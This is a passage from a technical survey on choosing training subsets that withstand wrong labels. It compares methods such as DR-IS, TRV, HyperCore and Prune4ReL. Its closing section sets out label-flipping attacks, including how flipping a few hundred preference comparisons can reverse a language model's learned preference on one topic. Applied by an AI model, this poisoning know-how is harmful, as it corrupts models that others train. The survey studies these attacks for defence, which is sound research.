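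$$\text{TRV} = \text{DR-IS} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\rho_j(1-\rho_j)$$

Some invented ranks show how they behave:

| Image | Ranks from three proxies | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy truck | 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.090 |
| Middling truck | 0.50, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.250 |
| Ambiguous truck | 0.30, 0.85, 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.248 |
| Frog labelled "truck" | 0.97, 0.99, 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.029 |
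| Frog whose wrong label one proxy learned | 0.98, 0.96, 0.20 | 0.132 | 0.204 |

DR-IS and TRV both exclude the ordinary mislabelled frog, because it is hard for all three proxies. They differ on the last frog, whose wrong label one proxy happens to fit. DR-IS puts this frog at the top of its ranking because the disagreement between proxies is large, while TRV places it below the middling and ambiguous trucks. Pruning depends only on which examples are above the cut, so a few such frogs can affect the subset, and TRV is the better pruning rule in most of the experiments.

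Sampling depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Each proxy's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the second term of TRV averages 1/6 over the data set, whatever the proxies have learned. This keeps the average TRV from falling below 1/6 and makes the scores rather even. An image that all three proxies rank near 0.9 still has a TRV of 0.09, about half the average, so it gets about half the usual visits. Its DR-IS score is practically zero. Under DR-IS, the few frogs that one proxy has learned get extra visits, but the many that get almost none outweigh them.

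Ranking the losses before taking their variance is essential, because losses of 8, 10 and 12 have a large variance even if each is the highest that its proxy produced and so has the same rank. With 25% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, selecting a quarter of the data by the variance of the raw losses gave a subset with 53% contamination, compared with 7% for the variance of the ranks.

### Results on CIFAR with synthetic errors

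With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, training on a random quarter of the data gave 81.8% accuracy, while training on the quarter with the highest EL2N gave 27.5%. Even if that quarter contained every wrong label, 60% of its labels were correct. But the correctly labelled images were hard for the proxy models, and including them evidently did not make up for the wrong labels.

In a more hostile test, Horváth and colleagues trained a network on the clean data, found the 25% of images with the largest gradients and gave each a random wrong label. They gave the selection methods only the corrupted data. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at $k$ = 25%. Area under the margin (AUM) is the network's score for the assigned label minus its highest score for any other class, averaged over training. The AUM method keeps the images with the highest values.

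| Method | Subset contamination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EL2N | 87% | 9.4% |
| Random | 25% | 74.7% |
| GMM-select | 0.05% | 77.4% |
| AUM | 0.1% | 79.7% |
| DR-IS | 7% | 81.9% |
| TRV | 3% | 85.9% |

EL2N's subset is more than three times as dirty as a random one. Among the methods that beat random selection, the two with the cleanest subsets have the lowest accuracy. Under the same attack on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 1.5% with EL2N, 51.5% with random selection, 61.0% with DR-IS and 61.6% with TRV. Across the main pruning experiments with noise, TRV beat random selection by 3.8 to 11.3 points.

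In these experiments, selecting a quarter of the images saves no computation in the final training, because the network trains on them for 640 epochs, as many steps as 160 epochs on the full data. The proxies add about 2% more computation. Training on TRV's quarter also beat ordinary training on all the corrupted images, which reached 74.9%. DivideMix, which corrects labels, reached 84.8% with all the images but took more than four times as long as training on a selected quarter.

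The ranking of the two scores reverses when they are used for sampling. DR-IS visited the mislabelled images 0.49 times as often as uniform sampling and reached 84.5%, while TRV visited them 0.72 times as often and reached 76.0%. To keep the average gradient unchanged, the sampler weights each example in inverse proportion to its chance of being visited, so a wrong label counts for more when it does come up. The corrupted data therefore still determine the direction of the average step, but steps on wrong labels are rarer and larger. This changes the course of training, and the network ends up fitting fewer of the wrong labels. The large weights also make early training unstable. In some settings, one run in three collapsed to chance during the first epoch. Gradually increasing the learning rate over five epochs prevented this.

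DR-IS does little harm when there are no label errors. Models trained on the quarter of CIFAR-10 it selected scored 0.64 points lower than those trained on a random quarter, while on CIFAR-100 they scored 0.56 points higher. Using it for sampling lowered the score on clean CIFAR-10 by about one point.

### Human errors and food photographs

Random flips might be unusually easy to find, so Horváth and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10N. Before training any final model, they trained the proxies, measured the AUROC of every score and wrote down their predictions that EL2N would do worse than random selection and TRV would do better. Both predictions held on both label sets.

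| Method | Aggregate: contamination | Aggregate: accuracy | Worst: contamination | Worst: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9% | 83.4% | 40% | 62.3% |
| EL2N | 31% | 48.0% | 92% | 5.4% |
| AUM | 0% | 78.2% | 1% | 76.9% |
| DR-IS | 4% | 84.3% | 30% | 71.4% |
| TRV | 2% | 86.5% | 34% | 66.8% |

EL2N had an AUROC of 0.92 on both sets. At that AUROC, the bound guarantees at least 23% contamination for the Aggregate labels and 68% for the Worst labels, and the measured values are well above both. Accuracy on the Worst labels fell below the 10% expected from guessing because human mistakes are consistent, so the network learned to label trucks as automobiles.

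TRV lost its lead on the Worst labels, where a third of its subset was mislabelled and both DR-IS and AUM beat it. AUM, by contrast, rose from 5 points below random selection at 9% noise to almost 15 points above it at 40%. The best method therefore depends on the noise rate, which the user may not know. When the labels of the highest-gradient images were flipped, AUM also overtook DR-IS at ε = 40% and TRV at ε = 45%.

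On the Worst labels, sampling with DR-IS reached 76.1% accuracy, against 63.7% for uniform sampling. Stopping earlier would have achieved most of that gain. Uniform sampling reached 77.0% at its best epoch, although finding that epoch required the clean test labels.

Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, gave more modest results. Its training labels contain natural errors, estimated at about 5%. At $k$ = 50%, DR-IS reached 82.9%, about the same as random selection's 82.7%, while TRV lost 1.3 points and AUM almost five. When the labels of the 25% of images with the largest gradients were flipped, random selection fell to 70.7% and EL2N to 35.5%. Flipped images made up 49% of EL2N's subset, out of a possible 50%. DR-IS reached 73.7%, TRV 75.4% and AUM 75.6%. The proxies here were linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, and these classifiers may disagree too little for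 DR-IS to work well.

### Where the guarantees stop

The counting bound holds for any score and any corruption, but it is often inconclusive. At $k$ = 25%, it guarantees that a subset is no dirtier than random only if the AUROC is at most 0.19. DR-IS had an AUROC of 0.25 in the test with 25% flips, so the bound allows contamination of up to 33%. The measured contamination was 7%, which the bound does not guarantee.

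Applying the bound also requires the AUROC, which can't be computed without knowing which labels are wrong. For users who don't know, Horváth and colleagues suggest estimating it by treating an example as mislabelled if every proxy gives its label a probability below one half. On the same data, this rule flagged 23% of the images, and 88% of those were in fact mislabelled. However, the estimated AUROC for DR-IS was 0.17, which is low enough for a certificate, while the true value is not.

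A second theorem gives a stronger guarantee. With enough independent proxies, DR-IS separates most wrong labels from the ambiguous correct ones, provided that nearly every proxy ranks those wrong labels near the top. Even under the most favourable conditions, this guarantee requires 465 proxies for a data set the size of CIFAR-10, so it does not cover the use of three. With the share of proxies that actually failed to rank wrong labels near the top, no number of proxies is enough.

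The condition about the proxies can fail. On a synthetic problem with 2,000 points in 20 dimensions and 10% of the labels flipped at random, four linear proxies disagreed about the mislabelled points as much as about the ambiguous ones. Training with DR-IS gave 53.9% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for uniform sampling.

When the scores are computed also matters, because networks eventually memorise wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned two pretrained networks on the Worst labels until they had fitted 99–100% of the errors. The loss and the gradient length then separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.73–0.76, compared with 0.85 for the loss of one small proxy after 20 epochs on the same labels. So the same errors can be clearly loss-aligned early in training and borderline later. Late scoring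 also makes DR-IS less effective. With eight proxies and 25% flips, its contamination was 3% with scores from epoch 10, 21% at epoch 30 and 32% at epoch 100. The epoch 100 result was worse than random, although the learning rate had risen again by then and may have contributed.

In the threat model, the attacker wants to lower test accuracy and may use a similar network trained on clean data, but cannot see the proxies. The defender has no clean data and can only select which examples to train on. The threat model excludes backdoors, attacks on one chosen photograph, and wrong labels designed to have ordinary losses.

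In one simple attempt at evasion, Horváth and colleagues flipped the labels of the 25% of CIFAR-10 images whose margins had fluctuated most while a network trained on clean data, hoping that the proxies would disagree about them. TRV still reached 83.8% and DR-IS 81.1%, against 71.0% for random selection. The attack relied on a single network to guess which images would be unstable, and did not check whether flipping their labels made the proxies disagree. A more determined attacker could train imitation proxies on each draft of the corrupted labels and adjust the flips until the flipped images had unstable or middling ranks, which both scores favour. Nobody has tested the scores against that attack. The experiments always started the proxies from the same three random seeds, and a user who reused those seeds would make the proxies easier to imitate.

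## Selection methods built to withstand wrong labels

DR-IS and TRV avoid wrong labels by comparing the losses of several networks. Other methods evaluate each example by its position in feature space, remove the hardest examples before sampling, or keep mislabelled examples that the final training procedure can correct.

### HyperCore

HyperCore trains a small network for each class to place images with that class's label near the origin and all others far from it. An image's distance $d$ from the origin therefore shows how untypical it is of the class. Each network trains for 100 epochs on batches in which half the images have the class's label. HyperCore then chooses the cut-off distance with the highest Youden's J and keeps the images with that label that lie inside it. A user who wants to keep a fixed fraction can skip the cut-off and keep the images closest to the origin.

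For the class "truck", the training loss uses the function $h(d)=\sqrt{d^2+1}-1$:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} h(d) & \text{if the label is "truck"}\\ -\log\left(1-e^{-h(d)}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At a distance of 0.5, the loss is about 0.1 for an image labelled "truck" and 2.2 for an image with any other label. At a distance of 5, the losses are 4.1 and 0.02, respectively. The second line also stops the network from placing every image at the origin, because the loss for the other classes would be infinite there.

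With $p = e^{-h(d)}$, the two lines of this loss become $-\log p$ and $-\log(1-p)$, the cross-entropy of a classifier that gives the image a probability $p$ of being a truck. On CIFAR-10, HyperCore therefore trains ten yes-or-no classifiers and keeps the images with the lowest loss on their assigned label. This is similar to SmallLoss, which avoids wrong labels but keeps mostly easy images. HyperCore's results on clean data are consistent with a preference for easy images. It beat random selection at $k$ = 1%, with 40.7% accuracy against 36.7%, but did worse at every kept fraction from 5% upwards. At $k$ = 10% it reached 71.1%, against 75.7% for random selection.

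To see how the cut-off works, suppose ten images have the label "truck", including two that show frogs, and 90 images have other labels.

| Cut-off | Images labelled "truck" inside | Other images inside | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0.70 |
| 2.0 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 0.78 |
| 4.0 | 9 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 0.68 |
| 5.0 | 10 of 10 | 50 of 90 | 0.44 |

The frogs lie at distances of 4 and 5. Moving the cut-off from 2 to 4 would add one more image labelled "truck" but also 18 images from other classes, so J would fall. The best cut-off keeps the eight trucks and drops both frogs.

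Moser and colleagues let this rule decide how much of CIFAR-10 to keep at five noise rates:

| Noise rate | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, HyperCore | Share of data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 90.8% | 94.8% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 29.4% |
| 30% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 41.2% |
| 40% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 50.5% |

These results are strong, especially because the method was not given the noise rate. At ε = 10%, it kept 83.6% of the images and reached 94.8% accuracy. Random subsets of clean data give 94.0% at $k$ = 60% and 95.2% at $k$ = 90%, so a clean subset of this size would give about the same accuracy. The method therefore probably removed most of the wrong labels.

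At ε = 40%, HyperCore removed half the data, enough to have removed every wrong label. But a random half of the clean data gives 93.3%, over six points more than HyperCore reached. Either HyperCore kept many wrong labels or the remaining images represented their classes poorly. Memorisation is one likely reason it would keep wrong labels, because each network scores the same images it trained on. Training on one part of the data and scoring another would reduce this risk.

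Moser and colleagues also note that Youden's J gives both kinds of error equal weight, although in some applications losing a rare, correctly labelled example matters more than keeping a mislabelled one. Another limitation they give is that the number of networks grows with the number of classes. Each class took about four minutes on CIFAR-10, so a thousand classes at that speed would take nearly three days on one machine, though the work is easy to divide among several.

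### Does HyperCore lead?

According to Moser and colleagues, HyperCore consistently beats the best existing methods, especially with noisy labels and small subsets. In their own table of results under label noise, it ranks first at nine of the eleven fractions of data kept. CAL beats it at $k$ = 10%, and both CAL and Forgetting beat it at $k$ = 0.1%.

The table also leaves out random selection and GraphCut, for which the coreset survey has figures. The last row gives random selection's accuracy on clean data for comparison.

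| Method | k = 1% | k = 10% | k = 30% | k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCore | 41.4 | 70.0 | 89.1 | 92.6 |
| GraphCut | 41.3 | 77.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| CAL | 36.8 | 71.3 | 83.9 | 89.1 |
| Forgetting | 35.0 | 66.4 | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| Random | 34.6 | 67.8 | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| Random, correct labels | 36.7 | 75.7 | 90.2 | 93.3 |

HyperCore ties with GraphCut at $k$ = 1% and trails it by 7.5 points at $k$ = 10%. At 30% it is ahead of GraphCut, but it leads Forgetting by only 0.2 points, less than the spread between runs. It wins most clearly at 50%, where it beats random selection by 4.4 points.

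Moser and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that HyperCore's advantage widens between $k$ = 10% and 30%. HyperCore leads the best competing method in their table by 4.6 points at $k$ = 1%, but trails by 1.3 at 10% and leads by no more than 1.0 at 20% and 30%. Its lead then grows to 2.0 at 60%. Large subsets suit the method because they must include some of the harder images it would otherwise leave out, while most mislabelled images still lie farther from the origin.

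The evidence that HyperCore is robust to wrong labels comes only from CIFAR-10, since the ImageNet experiment used the original labels. On ImageNet, HyperCore reached 49.9% accuracy at $k$ = 10%, compared with 55.3% for Forgetting.

### SubZeroCore

SubZeroCore keeps the Facility Location rule but gives each candidate a weight that depends on how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$f(S) = \sum_{x_i\in T_c}\ \max_{x_j\in S}\ s_j\,\text{sim}(x_i,x_j) \qquad s_j = \exp\left(-\frac{(r_j-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

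Here $r_j$ is the distance from image $j$ to its $m$-th nearest neighbour with the same label, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances within the class. An image whose distance equals the class mean has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.14 at two standard deviations from the mean and to 0.01 at three. The rule therefore reduces the weight of images in unusually dense neighbourhoods as well as those in sparse ones.

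The user does not choose $m$ directly but sets a target coverage, which was 60% in the experiments. A random subset covers an image if it contains at least one of the image's $m$ nearest neighbours, and the probability of that is roughly

$$1-(1-k)^m$$

Nine neighbours are enough to reach 60% at $k$ = 10%, and three are enough at $k$ = 30%. The features come from a network pretrained on other data, so selection involves no training and took about a minute at $k$ = 1%.

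For very small subsets, the published code appears to stop too early. Its loop multiplies numbers in the thousands together and ends when the product is too large for the computer's standard number format. With 5,000 images in a class, that happens at the 84th step. Moser and colleagues report 84 neighbours at $k$ = 1%, where the formula gives 91, a harmless difference. But at $k$ = 0.1% the formula gives more than 800 neighbours, and stopping at 84 gives an expected coverage of about 8% instead of 60%.

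The number of neighbours also affects which wrong labels the method can avoid. With 10% symmetric noise, about 56 frogs have the label "truck". At $k$ = 10%, a frog's ninth-nearest neighbour can easily be another frog, so its neighbourhood might look only a little sparser than a truck's. At $k$ = 1%, the 84th neighbour cannot be another mislabelled frog and will usually be much farther away. The density weight should therefore work best against scattered errors in small subsets. Pairwise noise would put about 500 automobiles among the trucks, enough to form a dense group at either setting.

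In the published test with 10% symmetric noise, SubZeroCore, CAL and Forgetting were the three methods whose accuracy changed least. SubZeroCore also did better than Facility Location. This comparison is the most informative because the two rules differ only in the density weight, so the weight explains the improvement if both used the same features. The ranking against the other methods is less informative because it compares accuracy lost rather than final accuracy.

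Moser and colleagues also state a lemma that the density-weighted rule is no more likely to select an outlier than the unweighted rule. They call the lemma informal and support it with an intuition instead of a proof. Even if proved, it would cover only outliers. A truck labelled "automobile" may sit in a dense group of similar vehicles, where the density weight does nothing to exclude it. The case for SubZeroCore's robustness therefore depends on the experiment.

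The weight slightly hurts performance on clean data when the subset is large. With VGG-16 as the final network, SubZeroCore reached 91.9% at $k$ = 50%, against 92.5% for Facility Location, but at $k$ = 5% it was ahead, with 65.7% against 48.0%.

### Coverage-centric selection

Coverage-centric selection, or CCS, responds to a problem with hardness scores: even on clean data, small subsets chosen by them give poor accuracy. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, attribute this to poor coverage. They measured the average distance in feature space from a test image to the nearest kept image. On CIFAR-10 at $k$ = 50%, the distance was nearly the same for a random subset (0.509) as for the hardest images (0.518). At $k$ = 10%, it was 0.589 for the random subset and 0.646 for the hardest images. Easy images tend to lie in the crowded parts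 of feature space, and a small subset of hard images leaves those parts empty.

Their remedy combines a cut-off with sampling:

1. Score every image for difficulty. One option is the area under the margin (AUM), which is low for hard images and usually for mislabelled ones too.
2. Discard the hardest share β of the data.
3. Divide the remaining range of scores into strips of equal width.
4. Split the budget evenly between the strips, starting with the one that contains the fewest images. If a strip has fewer images than its share, keep them all and divide the rest of the budget among the other strips.
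5. Sample at random within each strip.

Suppose CIFAR-10 has 5,000 wrong labels, β is 10%, and the budget is 5,000 images. With three strips, the result might be:

| Strip | Images after the cut | Images kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Middling | 9,000 | 2,000 | 22% |
| Easy | 35,000 | 2,000 | 6% |

Only the second step protects against wrong labels. Any that survive the cut will mostly be in the hard strip, where the method keeps every image. If 500 survive there, they make up 10% of the subset, the same share as in a random subset. In this example, the cut has to remove more than 90% of the wrong labels before the CCS subset is cleaner than a random one. Raising β would make that easier but would discard more hard images with correct labels, and the best value depends on a noise rate that the user may not know.

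On clean CIFAR-10 at $k$ = 10%, CCS reached 85.7%, about seven points more than random selection. Keeping the images with the highest forgetting scores gave 34.0%. On ImageNet, CCS beat random selection by five points. But in the clean experiments of *HyperCore*, a version of CCS that scores images by their gradients reached 73.1% at $k$ = 10%, below random selection's 75.7%. The paper's noise results leave out that version, so they don't show how much the cut-off helps.

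### Geometric Median Matching

Corrupt examples can shift the mean feature vector that Herding tries to match. Acharya, Dhillon and Sanghavi (2024), in *Geometric Median (GM) Matching for Robust Data Pruning*, replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples:

$$\mu_{\text{GM}} = \arg\min_z\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z-x_i\rVert$$

On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The ten images used earlier to compare selection rules had eight trucks at positions 0 to 7 and two frogs at 18 and 20. The trucks alone have a mean and median of 3.5. The frogs raise the mean to 6.6 but the median only to 4.5. If an attacker moved both frogs to position 1,000, the mean would jump to about 203 and the median would stay at 4.5. Corrupt examples cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far as long as they make up less than half of the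 data.

The method then selects examples one at a time. It keeps a running vector $\theta$ that records how far the picks so far have missed the target:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x}\ \langle\theta_t, x\rangle \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \mu_{\text{GM}} - x_{t+1}$$

The first formula picks the remaining example that points most strongly in the direction of $\theta$, and the second updates the record.

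A method with a robust target can still select wrongly labelled images. In the ten-image example, if $\theta$ starts at 4.5, the frog at position 20 has the largest product, so the method picks it first. $\theta$ then becomes −11, and the method next picks the trucks at 0 and 1, which pull the average back towards the target. One of the three picks has a wrong label, as with k-Center Greedy. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length would remove this preference for distant points.

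The guarantee concerns the mean of the selected subset. Let $v$ be the average squared distance of the uncorrupted examples from their own mean $\mu_G$. If the median is exact, then as the subset grows, the theorem's bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mu_S-\mu_G\rVert^2 \ \le\ 8\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\right)^2 v$$

where ε is the share of corrupt examples. The right side is about 10$v$ at ε = 10% and 72$v$ at 40%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half. For comparison, a single uncorrupted example drawn at random has an expected squared distance of just $v$. The bound therefore keeps the subset's mean from being dragged off to an absurd position but does not place it accurately, and it implies nothing about test accuracy.

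This protection matters when an attacker can insert arbitrary inputs. Relabelling leaves the images unchanged, so their features stay within the normal range. At ε = 10%, the mean of a large random subset of the images labelled "truck" shifts by a tenth of the distance between real trucks and the mislabelled images. That shift would break the bound only if the distance were more than 30 times $\sqrt{v}$, the typical distance of a truck from the trucks' mean. Random selection would therefore normally satisfy the same guarantee.

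The algorithm as stated also makes no use of labels. If it were applied to a whole data set at once, using features learned from other data, changing the labels would not change the selection, and the subset would contain about the same share of wrong labels as the full set. Running it separately on the images with each label may allow it to treat mislabelled images as outliers.

The method did better in experiments than this theory suggests. Acharya and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and trained two kinds of network on the selected images. Moderate, one of the methods compared, keeps images whose distance from their class centre is close to the median.

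| Method | VGG-16, k = 20% | VGG-16, k = 30% | ShuffleNet, k = 20% | ShuffleNet, k = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Matching | 28.8 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Moderate | 23.7 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 32.4 |
| Herding | 24.0 | 28.6 | 26.3 | 30.7 |
| Random | 23.3 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 31.4 |
| GraNd | 22.4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 30.9 |

Averaged over the four columns, GM Matching beat random selection by 6.3 points, compared with 3.9 points on clean data, so some of its advantage is specific to the noisy setting. However, Acharya and colleagues copied the other methods' results from an earlier study, so differences in code or training may explain part of the gap. Wrong labels reduced GraNd to chance on CIFAR-10, but here it averaged less than a point behind random selection. Its scores evidently did not rank most of the wrongly labelled examples highest, which makes this test less demanding than the CIFAR-10 one.

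### Searching with retrained models

LBCS and ReSGD compare candidate subsets by training models on them. In Xia and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST with wrong labels, LBCS did best of eight methods, including CCS, even when half the labels were wrong. It selected only about 935 of the 1,000 images allowed. LBCS accepts a slightly higher loss on the full data in exchange for a smaller subset, and Xia and colleagues credit this with reducing overfitting to wrong labels.

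Cai and colleagues report that ReSGD was more accurate than random selection and three other search methods at every subset size, under both symmetric and pairwise noise. ReSGD favours examples that a model trained on all the data fits well but a model trained on the current subset does not. This helps it avoid mislabelled examples as long as the full-data model has not memorised their labels. If it has, it fits those examples well too, and ReSGD tends to favour the ones that the subset lacks.

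### Prune4ReL

Prune4ReL is designed for the label-correcting learners DivideMix and SOP+. These train on high-confidence labels and also require the network to give similar predictions for strongly altered copies of the same image. If an altered copy of a mislabelled frog image resembles altered copies of correctly labelled frog images, this requirement moves the prediction for the mislabelled image towards "frog". A wrong label is therefore easier to correct when the subset contains similar, reliable examples.

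Park and colleagues turn this idea into a number. For each image $x_i$ in the full training set, they add up the confidence of its selected neighbours, weighted by similarity:

$$\hat C(x_i;S) = \sum_{x_j\in S,\ \text{sim}(x_i,x_j)\ge\tau} \text{sim}(x_i,x_j)\; C(x_j)$$

Here $C(x_j)$ is the highest probability that a briefly trained network gives to any class for image $x_j$, and τ is the similarity at which two images count as neighbours, 0.975 for CIFAR-10N. When Park and colleagues trained DivideMix on a random fifth of CIFAR-10N, it corrected images with high neighbourhood confidence much more reliably, although the benefit levelled off. The objective reflects this by passing each sum through the tanh function, which rises quickly and then flattens:

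$$\max_{|S|=kN}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(\hat C(x_i;S)\right)$$

Suppose a mislabelled image of a frog has three possible helpers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each with a similarity of 0.98. The first adds 0.71 to the objective, the second 0.22 and the third 0.05. The third place in the budget adds more if it goes to a helper for an image that has none yet.

A theorem links the objective to the learner's errors. In simplified notation, it bounds the training error by

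$$\frac{2\,|S|\cdot \text{Err}_{\text{clean}}}{\sum_i \hat C(x_i;S)} + \frac{2a}{a-1}\,b$$

where $\text{Err}_{\text{clean}}$ is the error of a model trained on correctly labelled examples from the subset, $a$ is the average number of neighbours, and $b$ is the share of neighbours that belong to a different class. Higher total confidence reduces the first term. Park and colleagues treat the second as negligible because $b$ is usually small. Trucks and automobiles, which human annotators often confuse, could be an exception.

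Park and colleagues also claim the 63% guarantee for greedily maximizing a submodular function. That guarantee requires each pick to increase the whole sum as much as possible, but their algorithm compares candidates only by the gain in each candidate's own term. The guarantee therefore does not directly apply. For example, the algorithm's first pick is the most confident image, even if that image has no neighbours.

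CIFAR-10N tests the method on real labelling errors. With SOP+ and the Random labels, a class-balanced version of Prune4ReL reached 88.5% at $k$ = 20%, one point more than random selection. On the Worst labels, it reached 84.9%, against 81.9% for random selection. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes and about 40% wrong labels, where it reached 52.9%, against 46.5%. On WebVision, a collection of images from web searches, it beat the other selection methods by up to 2.7 points. On ImageNet with 20% synthetic errors, it beat random selection by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

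Prune4ReL achieves these gains without selecting cleaner labels. At $k$ = 20%, 17% of its CIFAR-10N subset was mislabelled, about the same as in a random subset. At $k$ = 80%, 22.5% was mislabelled, so the subset contained practically every wrong label in the data. The model still reached 95.1% accuracy because SOP+ could correct most of them. The same subset would be a poor choice for ordinary training, which does not correct labels.

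### Selection compared with filtering and correcting

One could also filter out the wrong labels and then choose at random from the rest. Random selection's results on clean data show what this would achieve with a perfect filter. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10%, a perfect filter would leave 45,000 correctly labelled images, and a random 5,000 of them ($k$ = 10%) would give about 75.7% accuracy. HyperCore reached 70.0% with the same number. It did better than the perfect filter would at $k$ = 1%, but slightly worse at 30% and 50%. GraphCut beat the filter at both 1% and 10%.

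Real filters make mistakes, but HyperCore's cut-off seems to work well at this noise rate. Sampling 5,000 images at random from those inside the cut-off might therefore work better than keeping the 5,000 closest to the origin, because the sample would include harder images as well as easy ones. Random sampling after filtering would be a simple baseline for any method that first identifies suspicious labels and then ranks the rest.

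Correcting labels during training can be compared with selection directly, because Park and colleagues trained ordinary and correcting learners on the same kinds of subset. These are the accuracies for a fifth of CIFAR-10N with the Worst labels:

| Subset | Ordinary training | DivideMix | SOP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.6% | 83.2% | 81.9% |
| SmallLoss | 70.1% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Forgetting | 71.2% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
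| Prune4ReL | – | 83.7% | 84.9% |

On this data, correcting the labels improved accuracy far more than choosing the examples did. Compared with ordinary training on a random subset, choosing the subset by forgetting scores raised accuracy by 12.6 points, while keeping the random subset and switching to DivideMix raised it by 24.6. When the learner corrected labels, SmallLoss and Forgetting did worse than random selection, and Prune4ReL beat it by only 0.5 points with DivideMix and 3.0 with SOP+.

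Correction is less reliable when there are few images per class. A random fifth of CIFAR-100N contains about 100 images per class, about 40 of them mislabelled. DivideMix reached 30.5% accuracy on such a subset, seven points lower than ordinary training. Selecting the subset with Prune4ReL instead of at random raised DivideMix's accuracy to 39.4%.

Selecting data can also compete with correcting labels when the selection score suits the errors. In the high-gradient test of Horváth and colleagues, ordinary training on the quarter of CIFAR-10 that TRV selected slightly beat DivideMix trained on all the images, and took less than a quarter of the time.

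## Relabelling chosen by an attacker

An attacker who can flip at most $m$ labels faces two nested problems. The outer problem is to choose the flips, and the inner one is to work out which model the victim will train on the result:

$$\max_{\tilde y\ \text{with at most}\ m\ \text{flips}}\ \text{harm}(\theta_{\tilde y}) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta_{\tilde y} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i\in S(\tilde y)} \ell(x_i,\tilde y_i;\theta)$$

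Here $\tilde y$ holds the labels the victim receives, and $S(\tilde y)$ is the subset the selection method keeps. The harm might be the test error, the share of trucks the model misclassifies, or the attack success rate of a backdoor. Random relabelling replaces the maximum with an average over all possible flips.

Finding the exact solution is impractical for an ordinary neural network. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, call the problem intractable because solving it directly requires tracking each label's effect through all of training. With data selection, each attempt also requires a scoring run. Attackers therefore use approximations, such as the highest-gradient flips in the tests of DR-IS and TRV. Any measured attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and a defence that stops it may fail against a stronger attack.

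### Flips aimed at one class

The simplest targeted attack makes all its label changes in one class. Suppose an attacker relabels 3,000 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of trucks as automobiles. This changes only 6% of all labels but mislabels most of the trucks. Random relabelling at the same rate would mislabel only about 300 trucks.

Average accuracy can hide the difference. The accuracies in this table are invented:

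| Training labels | Trucks | Each of the other nine classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Random flips | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Flipped trucks | 43% | 93% | 88% |

Both kinds of corruption cost five points on average, but worst-class accuracy is 88% after the random flips and 43% after the attack.

How images are selected can weaken or strengthen such an attack. After the 3,000 flips, the label "truck" covers 2,000 images, all correct, and "automobile" covers 8,000, of which 3,000 show trucks. A random tenth of the whole data set would contain about 200 correctly labelled trucks and 300 mislabelled ones. With equal class budgets, as in the DeepCore protocol, random selection takes 500 images from each label. This gives 500 correctly labelled trucks and about 188 mislabelled ones, so most of the selected trucks are again correctly labelled. An attacker who knew about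 the budgets could relabel 4,800 trucks instead. The selection would then contain the 200 remaining correctly labelled trucks and about 245 mislabelled ones.

Concentrated flips also threaten the preference data that developers use to train language models. A label in such data records which of two answers a rater preferred, and a flip swaps the winner and the loser. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of fitting these comparisons, gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ depend on $r_a - r_b$. Suppose raters always prefer one kind of answer to another, and an attacker flips a share $\varphi$ of the comparisons between them. The best-fitting difference in scores is then

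$$r_a - r_b = \log\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}$$

The log-odds that the model learns for the originally preferred response are 2.2 when the attacker flips 10% of the comparisons, 0.4 at 40% and −0.4 at 60%, where the model has learned the opposite preference. If 500 of 100,000 comparisons concern one topic, flipping 300 of those 500 is enough to reverse the preference on that topic, although it changes only 0.3% of all the labels. If the 300 flips were random, only one or two would fall on the topic.

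### Flips fitted to a known learner

An attacker who knows how the victim trains can look for the labels that most affect the trained model. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) and Xiao and colleagues (2012) studied this problem for support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) cites both as evidence that label flips chosen by an attacker are harder to resist than random noise, because they can exploit the structure of the learning algorithm.

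For some learners the best attack is easy to calculate. In a support vector machine with strong enough regularisation, each training label contributes to a prediction with a weight that does not depend on the labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with two classes, an optimal attack is to flip the labels in order of contribution, largest first, until the prediction changes.

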